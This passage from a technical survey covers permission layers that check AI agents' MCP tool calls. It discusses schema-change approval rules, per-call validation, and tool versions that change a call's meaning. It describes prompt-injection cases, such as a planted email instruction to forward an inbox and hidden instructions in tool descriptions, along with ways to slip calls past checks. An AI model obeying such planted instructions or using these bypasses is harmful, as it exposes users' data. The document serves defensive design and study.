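| Rule | New approvals | What it would have let through |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | 2,004 | Only changes outside the definition |
| Pin the input schema | 1,197 | Reworded descriptions and titles |
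| Subset rule | 693 | 22 changes that SchemaCaps stops, 7 of which it judges amplifying |
| SchemaCaps, no labels | 645 | Reworded descriptions and titles; narrowings |
| Compatibility rule | 617 | All 412 compatible changes that widened a tool |
| SchemaCaps, labels guessed from names | 413 | Also widened arguments whose names give no hint of their role |

The compatibility rule would have required 617 approvals and SchemaCaps 645, but for mostly different changes. At least 412 of the SchemaCaps approvals are for changes that need no approval under the compatibility rule. More than half of the approvals under the compatibility rule are for the 333 changes that only narrowed a tool. An operator who switched from the compatibility rule to SchemaCaps would spend about the same effort on much more relevant changes.

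SchemaCaps has less of an advantage over the subset rule. Without labels, SchemaCaps keeps an approval only if [*S*′] ⊆ [*S*] and no declared default has changed or disappeared, so in theory it is stricter than the subset rule. But the subset rule required 48 more approvals, probably because the checker fails more often on a whole schema than on one argument at a time. With a better checker, a builder could get most of the benefit from the subset rule plus a comparison of defaults and annotations. The rest of SchemaCaps is worth having once the operator starts to label arguments as harmless.

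Pinning the input schema is simpler still. If an owner changes a tool's behaviour and tightens an argument in the same release, pinning triggers human review, whereas SchemaCaps does not because it detects only the narrowing. An operator with few tools may reasonably prefer pinning.

Whether a changed description should need a new approval is a separate decision. SchemaCaps ignores descriptions, although a hostile owner can hide instructions for the model in one. But Liu and colleagues found that rewording is among the most common changes to MCP tools, so a rule that covers it would require many more approvals. Pinning descriptions alongside SchemaCaps would have added at least 807 approvals, the number of cases in which only a description or title changed. The total would then be at least 1,452, which would undo most of the reduction in approvals compared with pinning everything.

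The figures show that such widenings occur but don't measure how common they are. The 84 flagged changes came from six servers, and 62 came from two of them. One of those two, which automates mobile phones, added the same two file-path arguments to 37 tools. None of the 84 came from the official reference servers. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the servers, the share of compatible changes that widened a tool ranged from 56% to 86%. The sample covers official servers and popular npm packages that run on the user's own machine, so it includes no remote services. Ameur and colleagues finalized the classification after seeing the data.

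The rules were tested by replaying six real widenings, including Desktop Commander's `shell`, a `webhookUrl` in the web-scraping server Firecrawl and a `target_project_id` in a GitLab server. Pinning and SchemaCaps suspended all six, and the compatibility rule let all six pass. In staged attacks, a scripted agent obeyed a malicious instruction in its inbox and tried to send a report to an outside address through a newly widened argument. SchemaCaps without labels blocked every attack that involved a visible schema change. The test used no language model, so it shows what the proxy refuses but not how often a real agent would attempt such a call.

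Calls wait while the proxy determines whether a changed tool needs a new approval. This took a median of 22 milliseconds and 10.5 seconds in the worst case. The researchers did not measure how many of the 645 requests a person would consider unnecessary, or whether people would answer them carefully.

### The same test for changes in policy

An agent's permissions can also grow when the policy changes but the tool doesn't. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the inclusion test to that case. Its language model writes a policy for each task and revises it as the agent learns more. A malicious document could mislead that model, so a separate program compares every revision with the current policy.

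Progent treats a new policy as a narrowing if it allows only tool calls that the current policy already allows, and applies it automatically. Any other change, including one that drops one permission and adds another, is an expansion and needs approval. Progent tells the two apart with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The solver looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the current one would refuse. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only stay the same or shrink, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

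In their example, a user tells the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent mail and posting a summary to Slack, so the model proposes to permit both, and this expansion needs approval. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model restricts messages to that name, and the restriction takes effect at once. One of the emails then contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model follows it and proposes to permit sending email, the solver reports an expansion, and the approver can refuse.

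On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks with planted attacks, only 6% of policy revisions were expansions, while SchemaCaps needed a person for over half of the schema changes in its sample. The difference makes sense because a policy for one task tends to get more specific as the agent learns details, while tool owners mostly add to their schemas.

Progent cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer and every expansion approved automatically. Because of those automatic approvals, the result isn't good evidence for the expansion check. The first policy alone, with no revisions, cut the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

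The solver runs only when the policy changes. If the storage company adds `notify_url`, a rule that tests only `recipient` allows more calls than before, but the solver doesn't run because the policy hasn't changed. SchemaCaps compares schemas and takes the policy as given, so it misses policy changes. A layer whose policies can change while the agent is working needs both checks.

### Browser extensions

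Browser makers faced the same decision years earlier with extensions, small programs that add features to a browser. An extension has to declare the permissions it needs. If an update adds a permission that carries a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the new permission, according to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*.

Chromium's *Extension Permissions* explains that Chrome decides by comparing the warnings for the old and new permissions rather than the permissions themselves. Some permissions, such as local storage, have no warning because Chrome's developers consider them fairly harmless. Others add nothing to what the user has already granted. For example, an extension with access to all Google sites gains nothing by requesting access to Google Maps. Chrome doesn't disable the extension in either case. The permissions without warnings correspond to the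 arguments that an operator marks as harmless in SchemaCaps, and in both systems the party that enforces the rule also assigns the label. Chrome's task is easier because its developers maintain one fixed list of permissions, whereas any tool owner can invent a new argument.

Chrome also keeps a record of every permission the user has granted and not revoked. If version 1 of an extension has a permission, version 2 drops it and version 3 restores it, people who installed version 1 see no new request. SchemaCaps compares each release with the last schema it accepted, even if it accepted that schema without requesting approval. If the storage company set a maximum length for `file_id` and later removed the limit, SchemaCaps would ask the operator to approve something they had already approved. A layer could avoid this by keeping the full text of every schema a person approved and comparing each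 new release with those as well.

Software that compares permission lists instead of the access they grant can ask for approval unnecessarily. *Revisiting permission prompt for Firefox extensions* (Palant, 2017) describes an update that replaced access to all websites with access to 193 Google domains. The update reduced the extension's access, but Firefox still told users that they had to approve new permissions, which immediately drew a complaint. A permission layer that only looks for new entries in a schema would make the same mistake when an owner replaces "any string" with a list of allowed values.

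Requests like these can cause developers to lose users. Maddock, in *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*, reports that the 50,000 users left over a few days, when the extension normally had about 700 uninstalls a day. Maddock needed the permission only to allow pop-ups on one website, but it also covered the camera, microphone and location. Many of these users had probably stopped using the extension long before.

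The effort of getting a new approval also affects which permissions developers request. Palant (2016) points out in *Why Mozilla shouldn't copy Chrome's permission prompt for extensions* that requesting too many permissions at the start is much easier than adding one later. Tool owners could respond to strict permission layers in the same way, by publishing an open object or a free-form `options` argument that never needs to widen. An operator can counter this only by being stricter about such schemas at the first approval.

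Mozilla's *Extensions in Firefox 77* (2020) reports that repeated permission prompts overwhelmed users and left some stuck on old versions. To reduce the number of requests, Mozilla made more permissions optional and encouraged developers to request them when the user first needs the feature. Maddock eventually did the same in Chrome. A permission layer could treat a new optional argument this way, keeping `share_file` available on the approved terms and requesting approval only when the agent first tries to send a `notify_url`. The reviewer could then see the actual address.

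Declining an update's new permissions is also less disruptive in Firefox than in Chrome. The previous version of the extension stays installed and usable, according to Mozilla's *Requesting the right permissions*. An operator can keep using the previous version of a server only if the server runs as a local package.

For remote servers, the nearest equivalent is to keep using the old definition. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* describes how this works in company workspaces. When an administrator approves a server, ChatGPT stores a snapshot of its tools and their inputs, and it applies no later changes until an administrator reviews and publishes an update. Enterprise administrators can compare changed tools with the old version, and new tools are off by default. Before the update is published, calls may keep working if the server's changes are compatible with the snapshot,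 but other changes can make them fail. ChatGPT does not notify administrators that a server needs review, so they may first hear of a change from a user whose call has failed.

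## Checking each call: unknown, missing and retyped arguments

The rules for voiding an approval take effect only after the permission layer has noticed a change, and the server may have been running the new version for some time by then. The layer therefore also has to check each call against the schema that somebody approved. The check has eight steps:

1. Identify the server and the tool.
2. Load the approved definition.
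3. Parse the arguments once.
4. Validate them against the approved schema as a closed object.
5. Write in an explicit value for each missing argument that needs one.
6. Evaluate the policy, and count missing values and errors as refusals.
7. Log the decision and the reason for it.
8. Forward exactly the arguments that passed.

In Python-style pseudocode:

```python
def handle(server, tool, raw_args):
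    try:
        record = find_approval(server, tool)              # steps 1 and 2
        schema = close(record.schema)
        args = parse_strictly(raw_args)                   # step 3
        validate(args, schema)                            # step 4
        args = fill_missing(args, record.safe_values)     # step 5
        validate(args, schema)
        verdict, reason = evaluate(record.policy, args)   # step 6
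    except Exception as error:
        verdict, reason = "refuse", repr(error)
    write_log(server, tool, verdict, reason)              # step 7
    if verdict == "allow":
        return send(server, tool, args)                   # step 8
    return report(verdict, reason)
```

Each function inside the `try` block raises an error if it cannot do its job, and `evaluate` also raises one if the policy engine takes too long. `handle` calls `send` only if the verdict is exactly `allow`. Because `handle` sends the call itself, a crash anywhere before that line, including in the logging, stops the call. In Claude Code, by contrast, a call proceeds by default if a hook crashes.

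The verdict can also be `hold`, which leaves the call pending until a person answers. If the person approves the call, the layer should start again at step 1, because the tool or the policy may have changed during the wait. Their approval covers only the arguments they saw. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends a time limit for the reviewer and an escalation path, so that an unanswered request doesn't silently block legitimate work. If nobody answers, the layer should refuse the call.

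### Finding the approval and parsing the arguments

The layer should look up the approval by the server's address or launch command together with the exact tool name. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, tool names should be unique within one server, but two servers may each offer a tool called `search`. A gateway that combines servers therefore needs to add a server identifier to each name. Names are case-sensitive, so a lookup that ignores case could apply the approval for `share_file` to a different tool called `Share_File`. The layer refuses the call if it finds no approval, or if the approval has expired or is suspended.

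Two programs can also parse the same JSON text differently. Suppose the arguments contain `"public": false` and later `"public": true`. If the permission layer keeps the first value and the server keeps the last, the layer approves a private share and the server opens the file to anyone with the link. *The I-JSON Message Format* (Bray, 2015) defines a stricter form of JSON that forbids duplicate names, including names that match only after decoding escaped characters, such as `"\u0070ublic"` and `"public"`.

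Large numbers cause a similar problem. Many programs store every number in a format that is exact for integers only up to 9,007,199,254,740,991. A file numbered 9007199254740993 may become 9007199254740992 in one program and stay unchanged in another, so the policy could approve one file and the server share another. Bray recommends sending such numbers as strings. The layer should refuse arguments with duplicate names or oversized integers, then use the same parsed object for validation, the policy check and the call it sends.

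### Rejecting, stripping or passing on an unknown argument

In step 4 the layer validates the arguments against the approved schema, which may be older than the one the server now publishes. The choice of schema matters more than where the check runs. In Caldeira's bank-transfer demonstration, a gateway only forwards each call to the server, which validates it against its own current schema. This stops malformed transfers but not calls that use a newly added argument.

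The layer should also close any object in the approved schema that the schema's owner left open, including nested objects. The Model Context Protocol recommends an explicitly closed object for a tool with no arguments. In a schema with alternatives, `additionalProperties: false` at the top level rejects even fields that the alternatives declare, so Caldeira's schema uses `unevaluatedProperties: false`, which takes the alternatives into account. Some tools need free-form fields, such as labels that users choose, and the operator can list those places as exceptions.

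When a call contains a field that the approved schema doesn't list, the layer can reject the call, strip the field and forward the rest, or forward the call unchanged. The table shows the effect of each option on two calls that share the budget with Ana.

| Choice | After change A, `notify_url` is an unknown address | After change B, `visibility` is `private` |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | The server shares nothing | The server shares nothing |
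| Strip | The server shares the file and sends no message | The server chooses the visibility, possibly `anyone` |
| Pass on | The server shares the file and sends a message to the unknown address | The server shares the file privately |

Stripping the new field is safe in the first case and dangerous in the second, and passing it on has the opposite result. The layer has no information about what the field does, so it can't determine which case applies. Rejecting the call is the only choice that is safe in both.

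Stripping is particularly dangerous when the unknown field limits what a call does. Suppose a tool that deletes old files gains a `dry_run` argument, which makes it list the files without deleting them. If the agent sets `dry_run` to true and the layer strips it, the server deletes the files and sends the agent a success message for an action it didn't request.

Forwarding an unknown field may do no harm until the server changes. If an agent guesses that a `notify_url` field exists and includes it before the storage company supports it, a server that ignores unknown fields does nothing with it. After the company releases Change A, the same call sends a message to that address.

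Some server software already strips undeclared arguments. In a proposal to add a strict option to MCP's TypeScript SDK, abloomston (2025) reported that the SDK silently ignored unknown parameters, so a tool ran with missing data when a caller mistyped an argument's name. The option would be off by default. According to ironmcp, a library that makes MCP servers refuse undeclared arguments, the official PHP SDK leaves schemas open to such arguments and drops them without an error. A permission layer therefore can't rely on the server to reject a field that the layer has let through.

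An internet standard from the IETF takes the same strict approach to unknown fields. It applies to OAuth, which lets a user give an application limited access to an account, and specifies how the application can describe the access it wants in JSON, such as permission to pay €123.50 to a particular merchant. The server that grants access must refuse any request with an unknown type, an unknown field, a field of the wrong type, an invalid value or a missing required field. These conditions cover most of the errors step 4 has to detect.

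### The tradition of ignoring unknown fields

Rejecting unknown fields goes against a long tradition in internet engineering. The robustness principle is to "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". For JSON messages, Bray recommends a version called Must-Ignore, in which programs ignore fields they don't recognize. New fields can then be added without breaking older software. Bray accepts that some protocols have needed the opposite policy, Must-Understand, but describes it as generally too restrictive and brittle.

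Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413), argue that programmers have applied the robustness principle too broadly. They still want software to survive bugs and attacks, but they no longer consider it best practice in every case to tolerate input that the specification doesn't cover. When programs silently accept faulty messages, the faults become permanent. Some widely used servers for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, closed the connection if a client's opening message ended with an empty extension, so clients had to arrange their messages to avoid the bug. Thomson and Schinazi consider tolerance especially harmful in a protocol's early years, which MCP is still in, because later programs have to copy the quirks of the first ones.

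Their argument doesn't rule out Must-Ignore. If a specification states what a program should do with a new field, the field is no longer unexpected, and ignoring it is part of the design. They limit their advice to software that people can update, and the Internet Architecture Board, which published it, was not unanimous. But they warn that the problems are worst where security depends on both sides agreeing about what a message means. According to a related document in the RFC Archive, firewalls and other software that makes security guarantees often block unknown capabilities on purpose.

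Must-Ignore works when the program that ignores a field is also the one that acts on the message. If the storage company's server ignores `notify_url`, it sends nothing to that address. But a permission layer can ignore the field in its check while the server still acts on it. The permission layer therefore should not follow Must-Ignore, even though the server can reasonably do so for the sake of old clients.

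Rules can also be so strict that operators stop following them. BGP, the protocol that networks use to exchange routes, once required a router to reset its whole session with a neighbour after one invalid update. Many operators' routers instead treated only the affected route as withdrawn, and a later standard adopted that behaviour, as Thomson and Schinazi recount. A permission layer should likewise refuse only the call with an unknown field and leave the server's other tools available. If the layer shut down every tool, operators would soon look for a way to turn it off.

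### Flags for fields that the receiver must understand

Some security standards combine the two policies by letting the sender mark which new fields a receiver must not ignore. One example is the X.509 certificate, a signed document that links a public key to its owner, such as a website. A certificate can contain extensions, each marked critical or non-critical. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008) requires software to reject a certificate if it doesn't recognise a critical extension or can't process its contents. Software may ignore a non-critical extension that it doesn't recognise, but must process one that it does.

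For example, the key usage extension can restrict a key to verifying signatures. A program that ignored the restriction could use the key for something the issuer had ruled out. The critical flag makes older software refuse the certificate instead. But Cooper cautions issuers that marking their own extensions as critical may prevent other people's software from accepting their certificates.

JSON Web Signature, a format for signed messages that is common in login tokens, has a header field called `crit` for the same purpose. It lists extension fields that the receiver must understand, and the signature is invalid if the receiver fails to understand one of them. In an example in *JSON Web Signature (JWS)* (Jones, 2015), the list contains `exp`, an expiry time, so software that can't process expiry times must reject the token rather than accept one that may have expired. The signature must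 cover `crit`, or an attacker could delete it. According to the text quoted in RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, receivers ignore any other header field that they don't understand.

These flags protect nobody if the receiver doesn't check them. Versions of the Python library PyJWT before 2.12.0 accepted tokens with critical fields they didn't understand, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-32597* (2026). Authlib, another Python library, had the same fault before version 1.6.4. NVD's *CVE-2025-59420* notes that if an organisation uses several libraries, one program could accept a token that another rejects, and an attacker could use this to get around a policy. A mailing-list message, *Lack of clarity in X.509* (2008), reports that browsers handled critical extensions inconsistently and asks what software should do if it understands only part of one. Cooper's rule about information that software cannot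 process suggests that the software should reject the certificate.

MCP has no such flag for tool arguments, and adding one would help only a little. The storage company would have to decide whether `notify_url` was critical without knowing the operator's policy, and a hostile owner could leave the flag off. A permission layer should therefore treat every new argument as critical until the operator decides otherwise, as SchemaCaps treats an unlabelled argument as authority-bearing.

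### Arguments of the wrong type

Step 4 also catches values of the wrong type, unless the validator converts them first, as many libraries do. Pydantic's *Strict Mode* explains that the library, which is widely used for checking data in Python, turns the string `'123'` into the number 123 by default and raises an error only in strict mode. FastMCP does the same by default because the applications that call tools may send `"10"` where a tool expects a number, but it has a strict option that checks arguments against the exact schema.

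Converting an argument to another type can lose information. The bug report *Parameter Type Coercion Ignores str Type Annotations* describes FastMCP turning string identifiers that began with digits into numbers, although the tool's author had declared them as strings. The conversion happened before the tool's code ran, so the tool couldn't recover the original identifier. If a permission layer did this to `file_id`, `"0071"` and `"71"` would become the same number, and a policy that allowed one file would also allow the other.

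The layer and the server may also convert the same value differently. Suppose the agent sends `public` as the string `"false"`. The layer might convert it to false, while a Python server that calls `bool("false")` gets true, because Python treats any non-empty string as true. If the layer checks its converted value but forwards the original string, it approves a private share and the server makes the file public.

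The layer should therefore refuse a value of the wrong type. An operator who finds that a model often writes page sizes as strings can permit that one conversion. The layer should then convert the value once, check the result and forward it in place of the original. Authority-bearing arguments should never have such an exception.

### Missing arguments

If a required argument is missing, the call fails validation and the layer refuses it. If an optional argument such as `public` is missing, its effective value is ⊥ ("server decides"), and the layer can either refuse the call or fill in a safe value.

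For `public`, the operator can record false as the safe value. The layer then adds `"public": false` to every call that omits the field. This is better than refusing the call because the agent can keep working and the value no longer depends on the server's default. It also protects against Change D, in which the server starts to treat an omitted `public` as true, as long as the server still applies an explicit false.

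The layer should take the safe value from the approval record, not from the server's currently declared default, which the owner can change. It also has to write the value into the call, because `default` in JSON Schema only describes a value, and an ordinary validator neither inserts it nor makes the server use it.

Some arguments have no safe value to send. For example, once an operator has approved `notify_url`, a caller who wants no message leaves it out. The operator can record that this argument may be omitted, and the layer then leaves it out of the call. If an argument has no safe value and may not be omitted, the layer refuses the call.

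An inserted value can also make a valid call invalid, for example when a schema allows one argument only together with another. The pseudocode therefore validates the arguments again after inserting any values.

### The policy decision and what the layer may cache

The policy should run only on arguments that have passed the earlier steps. By then, `recipient` is a string and `public` has a value, which avoids many of the missing-field and type errors that make prohibitions fail open. If the policy engine allows a call but reports that it skipped a rule because of an error, the layer should refuse the call. With Cedar, refusing such calls would be impractical without step 5, because the operator's rule against public links would produce an error on every call that omits `public`. Once the layer fills in the value, an error from that rule is rare and worth investigating.

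If the policy engine doesn't reply in time, the layer must refuse the call. Keeping a local copy of the policy and the approval records makes these refusals less frequent. The layer can then still evaluate each new call in full, but it may use a rule that somebody has since withdrawn. The copy therefore needs a maximum age, equal to the longest time the operator would accept a withdrawn permission still working. An operator might accept an hour for a tool that reads public documents and one minute for a tool that shares or deletes files. Once the copy is older than that limit, the layer should refuse calls until it can fetch the policy again, rather than extend the limit because the policy service is down.

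Caching decisions is riskier because the layer skips the evaluation. A cached decision should apply only to an identical call, with the same server, tool, account, arguments, schema hash and policy version. Without the policy version check, a layer that refreshes its policy every minute and keeps decisions for five minutes could keep allowing calls for almost six minutes after a permission is withdrawn. The check reduces this to at most a minute, because the old decision stops applying at the next refresh.

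The layer also shouldn't reuse an earlier decision for a call just because the call seems to request less. The IETF specification warns servers against comparing two requests field by field in most cases, because fields can affect one another's meaning. For example, removing `dry_run` makes a call shorter but allows it to delete files.

### Logging and forwarding the call

The log entry should contain the verdict, the step that produced it, the schema hash and the policy version. For a schema failure, it should also include the name of the field that failed. An operator can then tell a batch of refusals after a tool update from a policy service that has stopped responding. Argument values can contain private data, so the layer may have to shorten or hash them. The pseudocode writes the entry before it sends the call, so no call can run without a record.

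The layer should then write new JSON from the object it checked, because forwarding the original text would bring back any duplicate field or unconverted value. If the tool's owner has marked an argument to be copied into an HTTP header, the layer must also build that header from the checked object. Otherwise a proxy could route the call by one value while the server acts on another.

MCP also lets a server ask for more input before it completes a call. The client then repeats the call with the answers in a separate field, `inputResponses`, which the tool's input schema doesn't cover. For instance, the storage company could leave `notify_url` out of its schema and have the server ask for a notification address during the call. The layer should run the whole procedure again on the repeated call. If the policy doesn't cover the new answers, the layer should refuse the call or hold it for a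 person.

### Changes A, B and C

Suppose the storage company has released each change but the layer hasn't yet fetched the new definition. The layer still has the original schema, with false as the safe value for `public`.

After Change A, a call that sets `notify_url` fails at step 4. A call that omits it works as before, so the agent can keep sharing files while the operator considers the new argument.

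After Change C, step 4 rejects a list of recipients because the approved schema requires a string. The list never reaches the policy, so it doesn't matter how the policy's rules would have handled it. The agent can still share the file with Ana and a colleague by making a separate call for each.

Change B is harder. A call that sets `visibility` to `anyone` correctly fails at step 4. But if the agent sets neither `visibility` nor `public`, the layer adds `"public": false` and forwards the call to the new server, which no longer has a `public` argument. If the server validates its input properly, it rejects the call and the only harm is lost work. If it silently drops unknown fields, it shares the file with its default visibility, which could be `anyone`. The per-call check can't prevent this, because the call was valid and permitted under the approved definition. The layer also needs change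 detection, so that it can fetch the new definition and suspend the tool.

### ToolContractGate

Gupta (2026), in *ToolContractGate*, presents a working version of such a check, for tools based on OpenAPI descriptions. The operator writes a contract for each tool with its approved version, input schema and limits, along with a hash of the approved API description. The program compares each request with the contract in ten checks:

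| Check | The request fails if | Default result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contract | No contract exists for the ID it gives | Block |
| 2. Version | It asks for a version that the contract doesn't allow | Block |
| 3. Tool name | It names a different tool from the contract | Block |
| 4. Scope | The caller lacks a required permission | Block |
| 5. Input schema | Its arguments don't fit the schema | Block |
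| 6. Provenance | The API description didn't match its hash at startup | Block |
| 7. Side effect | It declares a stronger effect than the contract allows | Block |
| 8. Confirmation | It reports no confirmation where the contract requires one | Block |
| 9. Size | Its arguments exceed the size limit | Warn |
| 10. Audit class | It declares a less sensitive class than the contract | Review |

If a request fails several checks, the most severe result applies. Gupta tested the program on 45 invented requests, 35 of them unsafe and 10 safe. The ten checks together flagged all 35 unsafe requests, while schema validation alone flagged 8. Neither blocked a safe request. The program blocked 29 of the unsafe requests and sent 3 for review. The other 3 were over the size limit and got only a warning, so they would have gone ahead.

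The comparison shows that a schema can't catch a wrong tool name or a missing permission, which is unsurprising because it contains no information about either. The perfect score is weaker evidence because the unsafe requests belong to 12 categories that closely match what the checks look for, so it mainly confirms that the program does what its author intended. Ten safe requests are also too few to estimate how often the program would block legitimate work. None of the 45 requests tested the provenance check, so turning it off didn't change the score.

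Checks took 0.18 milliseconds on average, and 95% took no more than 2 milliseconds. These figures come from one run on a developer's machine, with no simultaneous requests and a timer that rounded down to whole milliseconds. They still suggest that speed isn't a reason to skip the check.

Some of the checks fail open when information is missing. If a request doesn't declare its side effects or audit class, the program skips that comparison. The confirmation check rejects a request only if it is explicitly marked as unconfirmed, so a request that omits the field passes. Anyone reusing the design should make these fields required and have trusted software fill them in. The same applies to the settings that turn checks off, because the experimental version doesn't verify who chose them.

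Gupta also confirmed that the program doesn't detect edits to an API description after startup. Its decisions stayed the same until a restart, when the provenance check began to block the affected tools. Hashing the file before every call would catch more of these edits, but not all of them. The program also can't detect a tool that starts writing data without changing its declarations.

The study did not use a live agent or enforce any decisions. The program returns a decision, and other software has to act on it. A blocked request still gets HTTP status 200, the usual code for success, with the decision in the response body. A caller that checked only the status would let every blocked request through.

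ToolContractGate also has a shadow mode, which runs all ten checks and records the resulting decisions but permits every call. In the test, it recorded the same 32 blocks and reviews as the enforcing mode and let all 45 requests proceed. Amazon's AgentCore Gateway has a similar setting, `LOG_ONLY`, and AWS recommends reading its logs on live traffic before switching to enforcement. An operator can use either mode to find legitimate calls that a strict check would refuse, such as those with numbers written as strings. Shadow mode fails open, so any existing permission check should stay in force during the trial.

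## Changes in behaviour that the schema does not show

In Change D, the server starts to treat an omitted `public` as true, while the definition of `share_file` stays the same.

A rule that compares schemas therefore has the same two inputs as when nothing has changed, so it must give the same answer. It can keep the approval and miss Change D, or void the approval at every check, so that no approval lasts. Ameur and colleagues included a change of this kind in their staged attacks. The attack succeeded under every rule they tried, including pinning, and they list the problem as open.

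Postmark, an email delivery company, reports that an impostor used its name to publish an npm package called `postmark-mcp`, built up trust over 15 versions, and in version 1.0.16 began secretly blind-copying users' emails to an outside server. According to Koi, the security company that found the change, the attacker had copied Postmark's genuine code and added a single line. Emails still arrived, so users had no reason to suspect anything. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected, but this is a guess based on 1,500 downloads a week.

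The package's version number did change, so an operator who had pinned it to 1.0.15 would have kept the harmless release. With a remote service, the operator may have no version number to check.

### When another version executes the call

The effect of a call can also change while it is pending, if the model writes it from one version's definition and a different version executes it. This can happen when a person takes an hour to approve the call, when the client retries after losing its connection, or when somebody rolls the server back to an older release. The call contains only a name and arguments, so the other version accepts it as an ordinary request.

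*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, a September 2026 study by Geonwoo Kim and Brent ByungHoon Kang of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), demonstrates behaviour changes that the schema does not show, using unmodified releases of public MCP servers. The researchers recorded the GitHub and Azure requests locally, so the tests created no real repositories or cloud databases.

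If a call to the `create_repository` tool on GitHub's server omits the optional `private` argument, version 1.3.0 requests a public repository and version 1.4.0 requests a private one. SamMorrowDrums (2026), the developer who made the change, explains in *fix(repos): default create_repository to private when visibility omitted* that automated workflows could otherwise expose source code and commit history by accident. The new default is safer, but it makes a rollback dangerous. A model that has read the 1.4.0 definition can reasonably omit `private`, and version 1.3.0 will then make the repository public.

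The table shows the study's four comparisons between releases.

| Server | Call | Older release | Newer release | Relevant definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Create a repository, `private` omitted | Public (1.3.0) | Private (1.4.0) | Changed |
| Azure | Create a Redis database, network access omitted | Public access on (2.0.0-beta.31) | Public access off (2.0.0-beta.32) | Changed |
| Git reference server | Compare files, with an argument that Git reads as an option | Creates a file (2025.11.25) | Rejects the call (2025.12.18) | Same |
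| DBHub | Change a database in read-only mode | Changes the database (0.22.2) | Rejects the call (0.22.6) | Same |

The Azure setting controls whether a database accepts traffic from the public internet. *Introducing the PublicNetworkAccess property to Azure Managed Redis* (Wang, 2025) describes the setting as a way for one team to create a database securely before another team connects it to a private network. If an older server executes the call, the database is exposed in the meantime.

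A permission layer that fetches the tool definition again after a person approves the call could detect the GitHub and Azure changes. It would miss the Git and DBHub changes, because they left the definition the same. In all four cases the newer release is safer, so the danger is running a call on an older one.

A change of session can have a similar effect. With OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, a model wrote a request for the task list in an empty session. After a reconnection, the same request returned a task from a different session in all three runs.

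Kim and Kang also tested whether a commercial agent would keep a pending call after its tool had changed. They used a hosted OpenAI model with the permission system of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and an invented tool with an optional recipient. The model left the recipient out, which was safe under the first version's default. While the call waited for permission, the researchers installed a second version with a different default, and the server sent a change notice. Across four ways of making the update, all 12 held calls had the changed effect. Six control calls, with a stable or compatible tool, had the original effect. The test shows that a change notice does not necessarily stop a pending call, but not how often this happens in practice.

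Calls can also reach the wrong version during an ordinary upgrade. The researchers ran two old and two new copies of GitHub's server behind HAProxy, a load balancer that spreads requests over several machines. HAProxy picked a copy at random without reading the call. Whenever a model had read the new definition but an old copy received the call, the result was a request for a public repository. Always sending each client to the same copy removed the mismatch. However, MCP dropped session identifiers in July, so the operator has to give the load balancer another key to route by.

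In another test, a gateway kept a saved list of tools from version 1.4.0 while Kubernetes replaced all four copies of the server with 1.3.0. Every call held during the rollback became a request for a public repository, although the address and the tool's name stayed the same.

### Formation-consistent dispatch

ToolContractGate, the contract checker described earlier, stores an identifier for each operation but does not verify that the running code matches it, as Gupta acknowledges. Kim and Kang's remedy, formation-consistent dispatch, adds that link. "Formation" is the moment when the model writes the call. A gateway between the agent application and the running servers handles the call as follows:

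1. Before a version goes into service, the operator signs a list of everything that could change what its tools do. The list includes the program, its configuration, its feature flags and the services it depends on. If any of these changes, the result counts as a new version.
2. When the model writes a call, the application stores it with the definitions the model read and a signed credential for the version they came from. The model never sees the credential.
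3. The application records limits on the call's effects, which the study calls its contract. For a call that creates `project-x` and omits `private`, the contract permits a private repository of that name at the user's authenticated GitHub destination.
4. If another version would keep this particular call within its contract, the application may record that version as a successor. The record can hold the original version and one successor, and nobody can add to it later.
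5. When the call is ready to run, the gateway checks that the original version is still in service and reserves it in the same database transaction. The operator therefore cannot retire the version between the check and the reservation.
6. The gateway may use the successor only after the original has fully retired, with no calls still running and none whose outcome is unknown. If the original is only temporarily unreachable, the gateway refuses the call or retries the original.
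7. Just before the effect, a final check compares the running program and configuration with the reserved version.

To judge a possible successor in step 4, the system needs a profile of the tool's code, which a person has written and reviewed. The GitHub profile covers the path from the `private` argument to the request that creates the repository. A program uses it to extract a rule from each release's source code. The extracted rule is that a missing `private` means true in 1.4.0 and false in 1.3.0. A separate process repeats the extraction and must get the same result. A verifier then applies the rule to the call's actual arguments and accepts the successor only if

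actual effects ⊆ predicted effects ⊆ contract

The verifier checks the second inclusion but assumes the first, which holds only if the profile covers every relevant effect of the code. If 1.3.0 is the proposed successor, a call with `"private": true` passes, but one that omits `private` fails because the predicted repository is public. If the code no longer fits the profile, the verifier issues no certificate for the successor.

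Once the model has written the call, later decisions can only shrink the set of permitted versions. If *A*(*t*) is that set at time *t*, then *A*(*t*₂) ⊆ *A*(*t*₁) for any *t*₂ later than *t*₁. An expiry or a revocation can remove a version, but a certificate issued after the call was written cannot add one. Even if the certificate correctly shows that a version is compatible, the person who approved the call never agreed to that version. If late certificates counted, whoever issued them could extend other people's approvals.

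This strictness makes sense when the approval covers which program runs and what credentials it can reach, but a person who approves sharing a file with Ana may care only about the effect. Kim and Kang accept that an organisation could instead approve in advance every future version that satisfies a complete contract. More pending calls would then remain valid after an upgrade, but a gap in the contract or the profile would affect versions nobody had seen at the time of approval.

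### Results of the study

The researchers formed and approved six `create_repository` calls under version 1.4.0. Three set `private` to true and three omitted it. They then retired 1.4.0, so that only 1.3.0 could execute the calls, and compared four policies.

| Policy | Calls with `private` set to true | Calls without `private` | New approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pinning | 0 of 3 completed | 0 of 3 completed | 6 |
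| Refuse the whole release | 0 of 3 completed | 0 of 3 completed | 6 |
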